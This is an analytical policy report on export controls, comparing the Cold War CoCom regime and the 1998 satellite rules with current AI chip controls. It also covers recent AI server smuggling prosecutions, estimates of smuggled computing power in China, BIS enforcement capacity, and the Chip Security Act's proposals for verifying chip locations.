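Nobody established how much harm the sales did. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would need to spend $25–30 billion in response. King's College London reports estimates ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, an article by the US diplomat Merton, traces the $30 billion figure mainly to an exaggerated claim that the Navy would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet. Toshiba said the Soviets already had French propeller equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba: Soviets Already Had Technology*.

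### What CoCom achieved

Estimates of CoCom's overall effect are almost as uncertain. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for policy on China, reports that the CIA soon found the Soviets catching up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits, because enforcement was weak. In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet chip industry was eight to nine years behind, but said export controls were only "possibly" a cause.

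These figures measure the gap between the two sides, and the controls explain an unknown part of it. Much of the rest came from the Soviet economy's difficulty in using what it imported. Merton cites a 1975 survey that found many of the 4,000 photocopiers Xerox had sold to the Soviet Union standing unused, while 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls Philip Hanson's study of Soviet technology imports authoritative. Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* makes the stronger claim that CoCom worked, despite constant complaints at the time that it didn't.

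The evidence best supports Hanson's cautious judgment that the controls probably delayed the Soviet military, but by an amount nobody can state with confidence. The drawbacks are also hard to add up. A presidential task force found that waiting for CoCom added an average of 40 days to most American export cases that needed its approval, and Washington's attempts to apply its own rules to allied companies caused repeated political crises.

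CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union, its main target, had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia, and no designated target countries. Members share a control list and exchange information about exports, but each decides for itself which exports to allow. Russia has obstructed updates to the list, and the United States has built its controls on China outside the arrangement.

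### Satellites as munitions

Congress passed the satellite law mainly to stop American technology from reaching China. It required the government to treat all satellites and their parts as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. It also took away the president's power to move them to the looser Commerce Department rules for goods with both civilian and military uses.

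Putting satellites under the weapons rules went against a principle that Congress had accepted ten years earlier. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the main export control law, as amended in 1988, allowed the United States to maintain national security controls on its own only if foreign suppliers lacked the item. That restriction no longer applied to satellites once they were under the weapons rules.

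The new rules applied to foreign satellites that contained American parts. Under the Commerce rules, a foreign company can normally re-export a satellite without an American license if less than 25% of its value consists of controlled American content. Under ITAR, even an insignificant American part made American permission necessary. *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State, found that the resulting uncertainty had encouraged other countries to develop "ITAR-free" satellites, which used no American suppliers.

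The American share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Merton blames the law, but it passed in 1998, so some of the fall may have come earlier. Foreign manufacturers were also improving at the time. The American share later recovered to about 50%, which Merton attributes to changes in commercial space policy unrelated to export controls. The market figures therefore cannot show how much business American companies lost because of the law. The ITAR-free satellites are better evidence, because their makers avoided American parts to escape the rules.

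The Departments of Defense and State found little security benefit in return. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 license applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions, and only 0.3%, about six applications, were denied or returned for lack of information. Foreign buyers could often get similar technology from other suppliers, and when they did, the US government no longer knew what they were building.

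Strict rules also put effort in the wrong places. The law required guards in Russia for a custom-made table that had held an American satellite, even after the satellite was on its rocket. But it did not require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers discussing how to modify a Russian engine for an American rocket.

The two departments recommended moving ordinary communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites to the Commerce rules. Congress returned the necessary authority to the president in the defense law for fiscal year 2013, and the Obama administration made the change in 2014.

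### Whether sharing a control matters more than strictness

Under CoCom, a Soviet buyer who wanted a nine-axis machine had to find a company willing to lie to its own government, whereas European manufacturers could legally sell satellites free of American restrictions. The satellite rules were stricter than CoCom but probably much less effective, because they controlled American companies closely but didn't control the supply. The CIA economist James Noren, whom Merton quotes, said the agency doubted Cold War controls for a similar reason, which was that the United States often failed to persuade other suppliers to join them.

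CoCom's decisions required unanimity, so its lists could include only what every member would accept, and the United States kept a longer list of its own. The Toshiba affair showed that a shared rule needs someone in each country to check the paperwork. For goods made in several countries, the two cases suggest that it is better to get the other suppliers to join before tightening the rules, though two such different cases cannot prove this.

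CoCom also lasted longer, 44 years compared with about 15 for the satellite rules. A common enemy helped it last, and so did secrecy, because some members might have had to leave if voters at home had learned the details. Toward the end, the satellite rules survived mainly because only Congress could change them.

The two regimes are closer in legitimacy. CoCom's secrecy and uneven enforcement gave companies such as Cyril Bath good reason to feel cheated. The satellite law was public and had a clear legal basis, but the government struggled to justify it to American manufacturers after its own review found so little benefit.

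### Using the two cases for AI chips

A buyer of AI chips who wants to avoid American rules has far fewer alternatives than a satellite buyer had in 2005. American companies design most of the advanced chips, and the foreign direct product rule extends American control to those made in Taiwan. Chipmaking tools are closer to the satellite case because Dutch and Japanese companies also sell them.

The comparison with CoCom is weaker in other ways. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones at absorbing foreign technology, so each leak is likely to help them more. It also notes that America's allies see China as a less direct threat than they saw the Soviet Union, and have more trade to lose. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* also argues that China's place in the world economy makes the problem harder, but concludes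 that Washington should lead a new CoCom with real enforcement.

Chip controls can also withstand many more individual failures than the control on propeller-milling machines could. Four milling machines could cut quiet propellers for years, so one successful deception defeated much of the purpose of that control. A smuggled server adds only its own computing power, and a Chinese company needs thousands of servers to train a leading model.

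The idea of controlling commercial technology like weapons came back in the 2026 debate over chip legislation. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to restrict AI chip exports in much the same way as sales of military equipment. His bill would write chip performance limits into law and let Congress block individual licenses. The committee approved it 42 to 2 in January (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). In November, Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite law, cited that law as a warning against adding three chip bills to the annual defense bill (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

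Tiahrt's warning is strongest where a bill would write technical limits into law or burden sales to friendly countries, because both went badly with satellites. It is a much weaker argument for selling advanced chips to China, since even the 2012 proposal to relax the satellite rules kept a presumption of denial for China.

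## Smuggled servers and how much computing power they carried

The largest AI chip smuggling case so far involves about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds them around Nvidia's chips. American prosecutors say the sellers lied about who was buying the servers, unlike Toshiba Machine, which lied about what it was selling.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to break export controls. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if for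 its own use. Super Micro delivered them through Taiwan. Company-1 then allegedly had a shipping firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of these servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of what Company-1 ordered for the defendants ended up there, but don't give a total.

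Citing anonymous sources, Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company, and one of the final customers as the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. As of May 2026, US authorities had not publicly accused either company. Bloomberg also found that OBON's server imports rose sharply in April and May 2025, just before a new rule would have required licenses for Thailand. The government dropped that rule before it took effect.

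*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. His plea does not prove the $2.5 billion total or anything against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. Chang has not appeared in court. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars* gave November 2 as the trial date.

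Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says the company is not a defendant, and in August the company said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Singapore is also investigating Supermicro. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that the company's cooperation was limited, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Supermicro disputes this.

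### Orders too large for the buyer

Prosecutors allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used the servers it was buying. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the servers would have needed 100 megawatts of data center capacity in a country that had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers in total.

Anyone who knew the size of the orders could have worked this out. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. An H100 alone can draw 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest of the server and the cooling bring that to perhaps 1.3 kilowatts per chip:

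80,000 × 1.3 kilowatts ≈ 104 megawatts.

Some US officials think Nvidia should have noticed. The company replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and that servers help such firms raise money for data center space. This is a fair general point, because a new cloud company may well order hardware before its building is ready, but it is less convincing for OBON, whose announced project was a small data center in Bangkok. Nobody has accused Nvidia of helping smugglers. Whether an oversized order amounts to knowledge under the EAR depends on what else the seller knew.

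Super Micro's compliance staff audited Company-1 in October 2024 and paused shipments, after sales to the customer had reached nearly $100 million in the quarter ending that June. The staff paused shipments again in April 2025 but quickly lifted the hold, then ordered another review in August. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared for that review by filling warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers. Several days after the visit, BIS asked for a stop to all shipments to Company-1. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the defendants also prepared for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, and surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas.

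Super Micro also had a financial reason to accept the answers it got. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that one in every 20 dollars the company earned in 2024 and 2025 came from the alleged front company.

Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion of servers amounted to about 141,000 H100e. At the same ratio, the $510 million of servers allegedly shipped in about three weeks amounted to about 29,000 H100e. That is slightly fewer than the 32,000 needed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, a regulatory threshold, in 90 days.

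### Other prosecutions

The Justice Department announced in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a Texas investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s under false shipping papers. More than $50 million of the funding came by wire transfer from China.

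The hardware that reached China may have been worth much less than $160 million. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 chips as having arrived. At around $30,000 each, they would be worth about a third of that total. Authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Prosecutors also charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, over related shipments. Those charges were unproven when prosecutors announced the case in December 2025.

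The Taiwanese case is unusual in giving a clear count of both the servers that got through and those that didn't. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that 74 of the 130 servers allegedly reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, while the other 56 never left Taiwan. The 74 servers would have carried roughly 600 chips if each held eight. Nvidia's review process requires staff to visit customers who buy more than eight such servers, but prosecutors describe the Nvidia manager as the "key figure" who authorized the chips' release.

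On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer in California. He allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly sold them to the Chinese government while claiming the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, where the seller needed no license. The indictment cites one order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. A packing list shows them going to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian official soon afterwards that all 27 had gone on to China. No court has yet tested these allegations.

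Some schemes fail before anything ships. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged plan to buy restricted chips through Thailand. According to The Daily Signal, the three defendants tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, and the purchases had failed by February 2024. Nvidia and Super Micro had tipped off federal investigators. The same company can therefore be both where a scheme starts and a source of leads for investigators, so it is hard to judge sellers by a single case.

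In a joint statement on the separate Megaspeed investigation, the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

### From known cases to a total

Known cases are only part of the smuggling, so estimating the total requires an assumption about the rest. Epoch AI combined two separate estimates of the smuggled chips that reached China in 2024 and 2025, one based on diversion from lawful supply chains and the other on resale inside China.

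The diversion estimate starts from a list of public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Super Micro accounts for half of that, and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, for most of the rest. Epoch AI then makes three adjustments:

1. It discounts each large case for the chance that fewer chips reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers did, and anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centers.
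2. It cuts the total by about a fifth, because some of the reports may be wrong.
3. It divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators or journalists have found.

Taking the middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation. Three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the smaller cases come to about 191,000 H100e. With a fifth removed and a detection rate of 25%, the total is

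191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e.

Epoch AI repeatedly drew random values from each range instead of using the midpoints, and got a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI judged the median to be about 25%, informed by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It chose a higher figure than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Its range is 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. In the rough calculation above, a 10% rate gives 1.5 million H100e and an 80% rate gives 190,000, so uncertainty about detection accounts for nearly the whole interval of the estimate.

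The true rate may be higher than 25%, because large schemes leave more evidence than small ones. A single customer buying $2.5 billion of servers is more likely to attract auditors than a trader with a few dozen chips. If investigators tend to find the big schemes, they could miss most smugglers and still know about a large part of the smuggled computing power. On the other hand, investigations can stay secret for months. BIS asked for the hold on Company-1 in August 2025, and the public learned about it only in March 2026.

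The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal within China, so sellers can advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops offering restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers operated that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Typical values from those ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI raised the upper limit for the months in 2025 when the H20 was off sale, because one dealer reportedly sold $400 million of chips then. It also added about a fifth for chips that companies brought in without going through the open market. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

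Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The result was 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, this is closer to the higher estimate because both distributions have a long upper tail and averaging raises the median.

Averaging also narrows the range. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than either estimate's own, although combining them added no new evidence. The two estimates share some sources, since several smuggling cases appear in both. The lower limit may therefore be less certain than a 90% interval implies.

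### Other estimates and the Malaysian trade gap

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, made the first detailed estimate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock suggested a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered these figures unreliable.

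ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added an estimate for 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions to H100e, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

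ChinaTalk calculated its total by adding its own 2025 figure to CNAS's 140,000 chips, counting each of those chips as one H100. Many of them were older A100s, and with Epoch AI's conversion the total would be about 415,000 H100 equivalents.

Most of the remaining difference comes from which chips people smuggled. Epoch AI assumed about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each with the computing power of roughly 2.5 H100s. The Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting on the Chinese market support the view that Blackwells made up a large share.

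The agreement between these estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure and Epoch AI took its ranges for the number and size of sellers largely from CNAS. A single new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro charges became public.

Customs records offer a check that does not depend on a detection rate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because smugglers have much more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials than from Chinese ones. However, two countries' trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit,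 and not every server contains AI chips.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap was AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100e at the Super Micro ratio of dollars to computing power. The figure would be about 90,000 if importers declared the resale price, which can be double the manufacturer's. Either figure is large for a route through one country and makes a total far below Epoch AI's lower limit hard to believe. The records cannot show whether the total was 500,000 or 1.5 million H100e.

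### China's share with and without smuggling

ChinaTalk estimates that China had about 460,000 H100e of lawfully imported chips and 904,000 of domestic ones, and that its companies could use another 1,026,000 by renting chips abroad. It sets these against a world total of about 20 million. Adding Epoch AI's smuggling figures gives China's share in each case:

| Smuggled (H100e) | Total inside China (H100e) | Share of world total | Share including rented chips abroad |
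|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,364,000 | 6.8% | 12.0% |
| 290,000 | 1,654,000 | 8.3% | 13.4% |
| 660,000 | 2,024,000 | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| 1,600,000 | 2,964,000 | 14.8% | 20.0% |

Smuggling raised the share of the world's computing power in China from about 7% to about 10%, according to the central estimate. The low estimate is an increase of 1.5 percentage points. Under the high estimate, smuggling more than doubled the share and supplied over half of the country's computing power. In a separate analysis of customs records, Epoch AI found that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

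Judging the controls also requires a guess at what China would have bought without them. Chinese companies accounted for roughly a fifth of Nvidia's sales in 2022. If they had kept buying a fifth of the world total, they would have bought 4 million H100e. They bought 460,000 lawfully, so on this assumption the controls forbade the purchase of about 3.54 million more.

All smuggled computing power counts as a leak, but only the share of renting and domestic production that the controls caused counts, and nobody knows how large that share is. The next table shows how much access the controls removed if that share is half, and if it is all.

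| Smuggled (H100e) | Access removed if controls caused half | Access removed if controls caused all |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 2,285,000 | 1,320,000 |
| 660,000 | 1,915,000 | 950,000 |
| 1,600,000 | 975,000 | 10,000 |

In five of the six cases, the controls still denied China a great deal of computing power, in at least one case more than it had inside its borders. In the sixth, they denied it almost nothing. That result depends on both the highest estimate of smuggling and the assumption that China would have made no AI chips and rented none abroad if it could have bought them freely. That assumption is very unlikely to be true, since China was promoting its own chip industry long before 2022.

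The assumption about lawful demand matters about as much as the smuggling estimate, so better evidence about smuggling would settle only part of the argument about effectiveness. If Chinese companies would have bought 15% of the world total instead of 20%, every figure in the table would fall by a million H100e. Three of the six would become negative, two of them slightly and the other by almost a million.

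The count may also overstate how much smuggled chips are worth to their owners. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service the chips if they broke down, and says it is uncertain how well other engineers could keep a large cluster running.

### The people who enforce the controls

BIS is a small agency for a trade of this size. In June 2025, CNAS put BIS's yearly budget at $191 million and its spending on export enforcement at about $55 million. CNAS estimated that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than twice that enforcement spending. The White House had asked Congress to raise BIS's budget by 64%, to $313 million, for fiscal year 2026.

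RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, reports that BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas. BIS requested 290 more in its latest budget submission. The article also relays a report in The Atlantic that the Commerce Department assigned some BIS agents to guard Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Two former officials said that three or four agents usually guarded him at a time. The department confirmed temporary assignments, citing credible threats against Lutnick. It is unknown whether the assignments delayed any smuggling case. In November 2026 the department's inspector general began an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

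Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of them. The checks covered every kind of controlled good, and almost all took place after delivery. If about a dozen officers did this work, each made around 135 checks that year, or two or three a week. That pace leaves little time to find out whether the servers in a warehouse work.

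Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq. Much of the increase came from very few cases. A $95 million penalty against Cadence, a chip-design software company, made up nearly nine-tenths of the $108 million in administrative penalties. That case did not involve smuggled AI chips.

Even the record penalty total is small compared with the trade in smuggled chips. At the Super Micro ratio, the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025 cost about $8.5 billion from the manufacturer. That year's penalties would be less than 4% of this amount even if they had all fallen on AI chip smugglers. But penalties lag behind offenses, so smuggling in 2025 may still lead to large penalties later.

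### Whether smuggling pays

A simple calculation shows how large a fine would have to be to deter a smuggler who cared only about money. With everything measured as a share of what the chips cost,

expected profit = resale margin − (chance of a fine × size of the fine).

Smugglers make a margin of 50% to 100% at the resale prices Epoch AI reports, ignoring broker and shipping costs. Smuggling stops being profitable on average when the fine equals the margin divided by the chance of being fined.

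| Chance of a fine | Fine needed at a 50% margin | Fine needed at a 100% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 times the chips' cost | 10 times |
| 25% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 0.6 times | 1.25 times |

ECRA lets BIS impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction. With a 25% chance of a fine, that maximum would just cancel the smuggler's expected profit at the lower margin and leave a large one at the higher margin. The real chance is probably below 25%, because Epoch AI's detection rate includes schemes that only journalists have uncovered. A company abroad may also never pay an American fine.

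The risk of prison can deter people within reach of a court. Conspiring to violate ECRA carries a sentence of up to 20 years, and few sellers would accept a one-in-four chance of a long sentence for their employer's profit. Hsu and Sun have both appeared before American judges, but Chang has not, and buyers in China have little to fear from American prosecutors.

If better enforcement lets fewer chips through, the ones that arrive may sell for more. The higher price would raise smugglers' margins and attract new smugglers, but it would also limit how many chips each Chinese buyer can afford.

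CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that pending legislation in Congress might raise the fines, and reports that the government has slowed its training and outreach for exporters, which leaves honest companies facing larger penalties with less help in avoiding them. In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of paying it, but against a broker with no assets in the United States, more investigators would probably do more than larger fines, because they can stop a shipment even when nobody can collect a penalty. The 290 agents that BIS has requested would more than double its force.

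## The Chip Security Act and proposals to track chips

The smugglers in the Super Micro case relied on the difficulty of checking where a server was after delivery. The Chip Security Act would require AI chips sent abroad to have a way to check their location. It is the most serious attempt so far to enforce the controls thoroughly, and much of the cost would fall on sellers and buyers who obey them.

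### The December 2026 defense bill

Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, lead the bill in the House of Representatives, according to *Action Alert* (2026), an appeal for votes by the advocacy group FDD Action. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (Office of Representative Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) notes that the Super Micro indictment a week earlier had made the bill more urgent.

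In July, Senate leaders put the Chip Security Act into a planned amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The amendment's two companion measures were the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking tools. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage".

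Support grew in November, after a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader of the House both backed adding chip restrictions to the final bill. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures. According to Bloomberg reporter Eastland, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and negotiators had changed them very little.

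As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not passed the package. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the Senate majority leader hoped to attach the NDAA to a bill that would keep the government open after December 11. Some Democrats want the package to cut off money for the war with Iran, and this dispute could still delay it. But Congress has passed an NDAA every year for half a century, so the three measures will probably become law. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House successfully lobbied to remove a similar chip measure from the defense bill.

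### What the bill would require

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June for the House's defense bill, is the most detailed recent version, though the final wording may differ. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI data center chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to check reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country under an American arms embargo, or to any other country that Commerce names.

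Despite the name, a mechanism need not be part of the chip. The bill accepts four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another firm that Commerce considers reliable, that it still controls all its chips;
- location checks that use signals between the chip and a trusted server;
- anything else that Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

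The duty would fall on companies that design, export or resell the chips. A manufacturer such as TSMC would not have to provide a mechanism for chips that another company designed. However, Commerce could keep a register of each chip's location and user, and could demand information for the register from anyone involved in making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips. A violation would count as a violation of ECRA and carry the same penalties.

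The bill has become looser over time. The version the House Rules Committee (2025) posted in August 2025 required a mechanism that permitted location verification, so a paper inventory alone would not have been enough. Rehman (2026), a blogger who read the March 2026 text, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original deadline was 180 days rather than a year. The March text also required companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when they found signs of tampering. Under the June version, Commerce "may" require those reports.

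The June version also makes the whole requirement depend on Commerce's own recommendations, due 210 days after the bill becomes law. Commerce could meet its obligation by recommending as little as annual inventories. Stronger mechanisms would follow a study due within two years, and putting its findings into effect could take up to two more. If the bill passes in December 2026, the basic requirement may not start until December 2027, and the stronger one may not start until December 2030. Chips already abroad would need a mechanism only if someone moved them again.

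### Checking location by the speed of light

For a timing check, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go both ways,

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

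Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from a landmark server in Singapore, and a signal takes 4 milliseconds to travel from the server to the chip and back. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometers from Singapore. It cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away. The chip is probably closer than 600 kilometers, since signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route.

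A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can only add to this delay, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Kuala Lumpur. But if a busy network slowed a reply from Kuala Lumpur to 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometers, a range that includes Shenzhen. A slow reply alone therefore doesn't prove that a chip has been moved, and the method works best with landmark servers close to the data centers.

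The timing check also depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who copied the key could answer from an ordinary computer in Malaysia. An unplugged chip cannot reply at all, and Avellar and Grunewald (2026) accept in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

That gap would have mattered in the Super Micro case. Non-working replicas could not have responded to a landmark server, so thousands of chips would have stopped responding. But Company-1 could have said that the chips were in storage until its data center was ready, an explanation similar to the one Nvidia later gave for large orders by startups. The check would have given investigators a good reason to visit months earlier, but it would not have proved that anything was wrong.

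*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware checks should be judged by whether tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections, not by whether they make cheating impossible. An imperfect check can still deter smugglers whom the United States can penalize, because it raises their chance of being fined.

### Inspections and shipping records

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the government or companies could put in place within about a year. The table gives their ratings for seven of them, along with the main gap each leaves.

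| Method | Readiness | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing checks | New | High | Low | Chips in transit or storage |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | High | What happens between visits |
| Remote video inspection | Fairly established | Medium | Fairly high, for setup only | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Asking for random chips back at short notice | New | High | Fairly high | Who was using the chips |
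| Shipping and export records | Fairly established | Low | Low | Forged papers and later resale |
| Stricter checks on buyers | Established | Medium | Low | What the buyer does after the sale |
| Audits of rented computing power | New | Medium | Fairly high | Customers who use several providers |

An inspector can check a random sample of servers instead of every one. If a fifth of the machines in a warehouse are replicas, a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one, since 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99. If only one in 20 is a replica, the chance falls to 64%. Both figures assume that the inspector turns the sampled machines on. Avellar and Grunewald recount that a defendant in the Super Micro case posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection, so they also want inspectors to check the credentials of the people who show them around.

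Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, which would give cheaters time to prepare. Commerce could fix this when it writes the rule.

Inspectors also need to know which chips should be present. BIS's export filings show what a company has shipped over time, not what is in a building today, and most buyers do not have to keep inventory logs for BIS. The register in the Chip Security Act would help with this and may be more useful than some of the mechanisms, but the Act would not require Commerce to create it.

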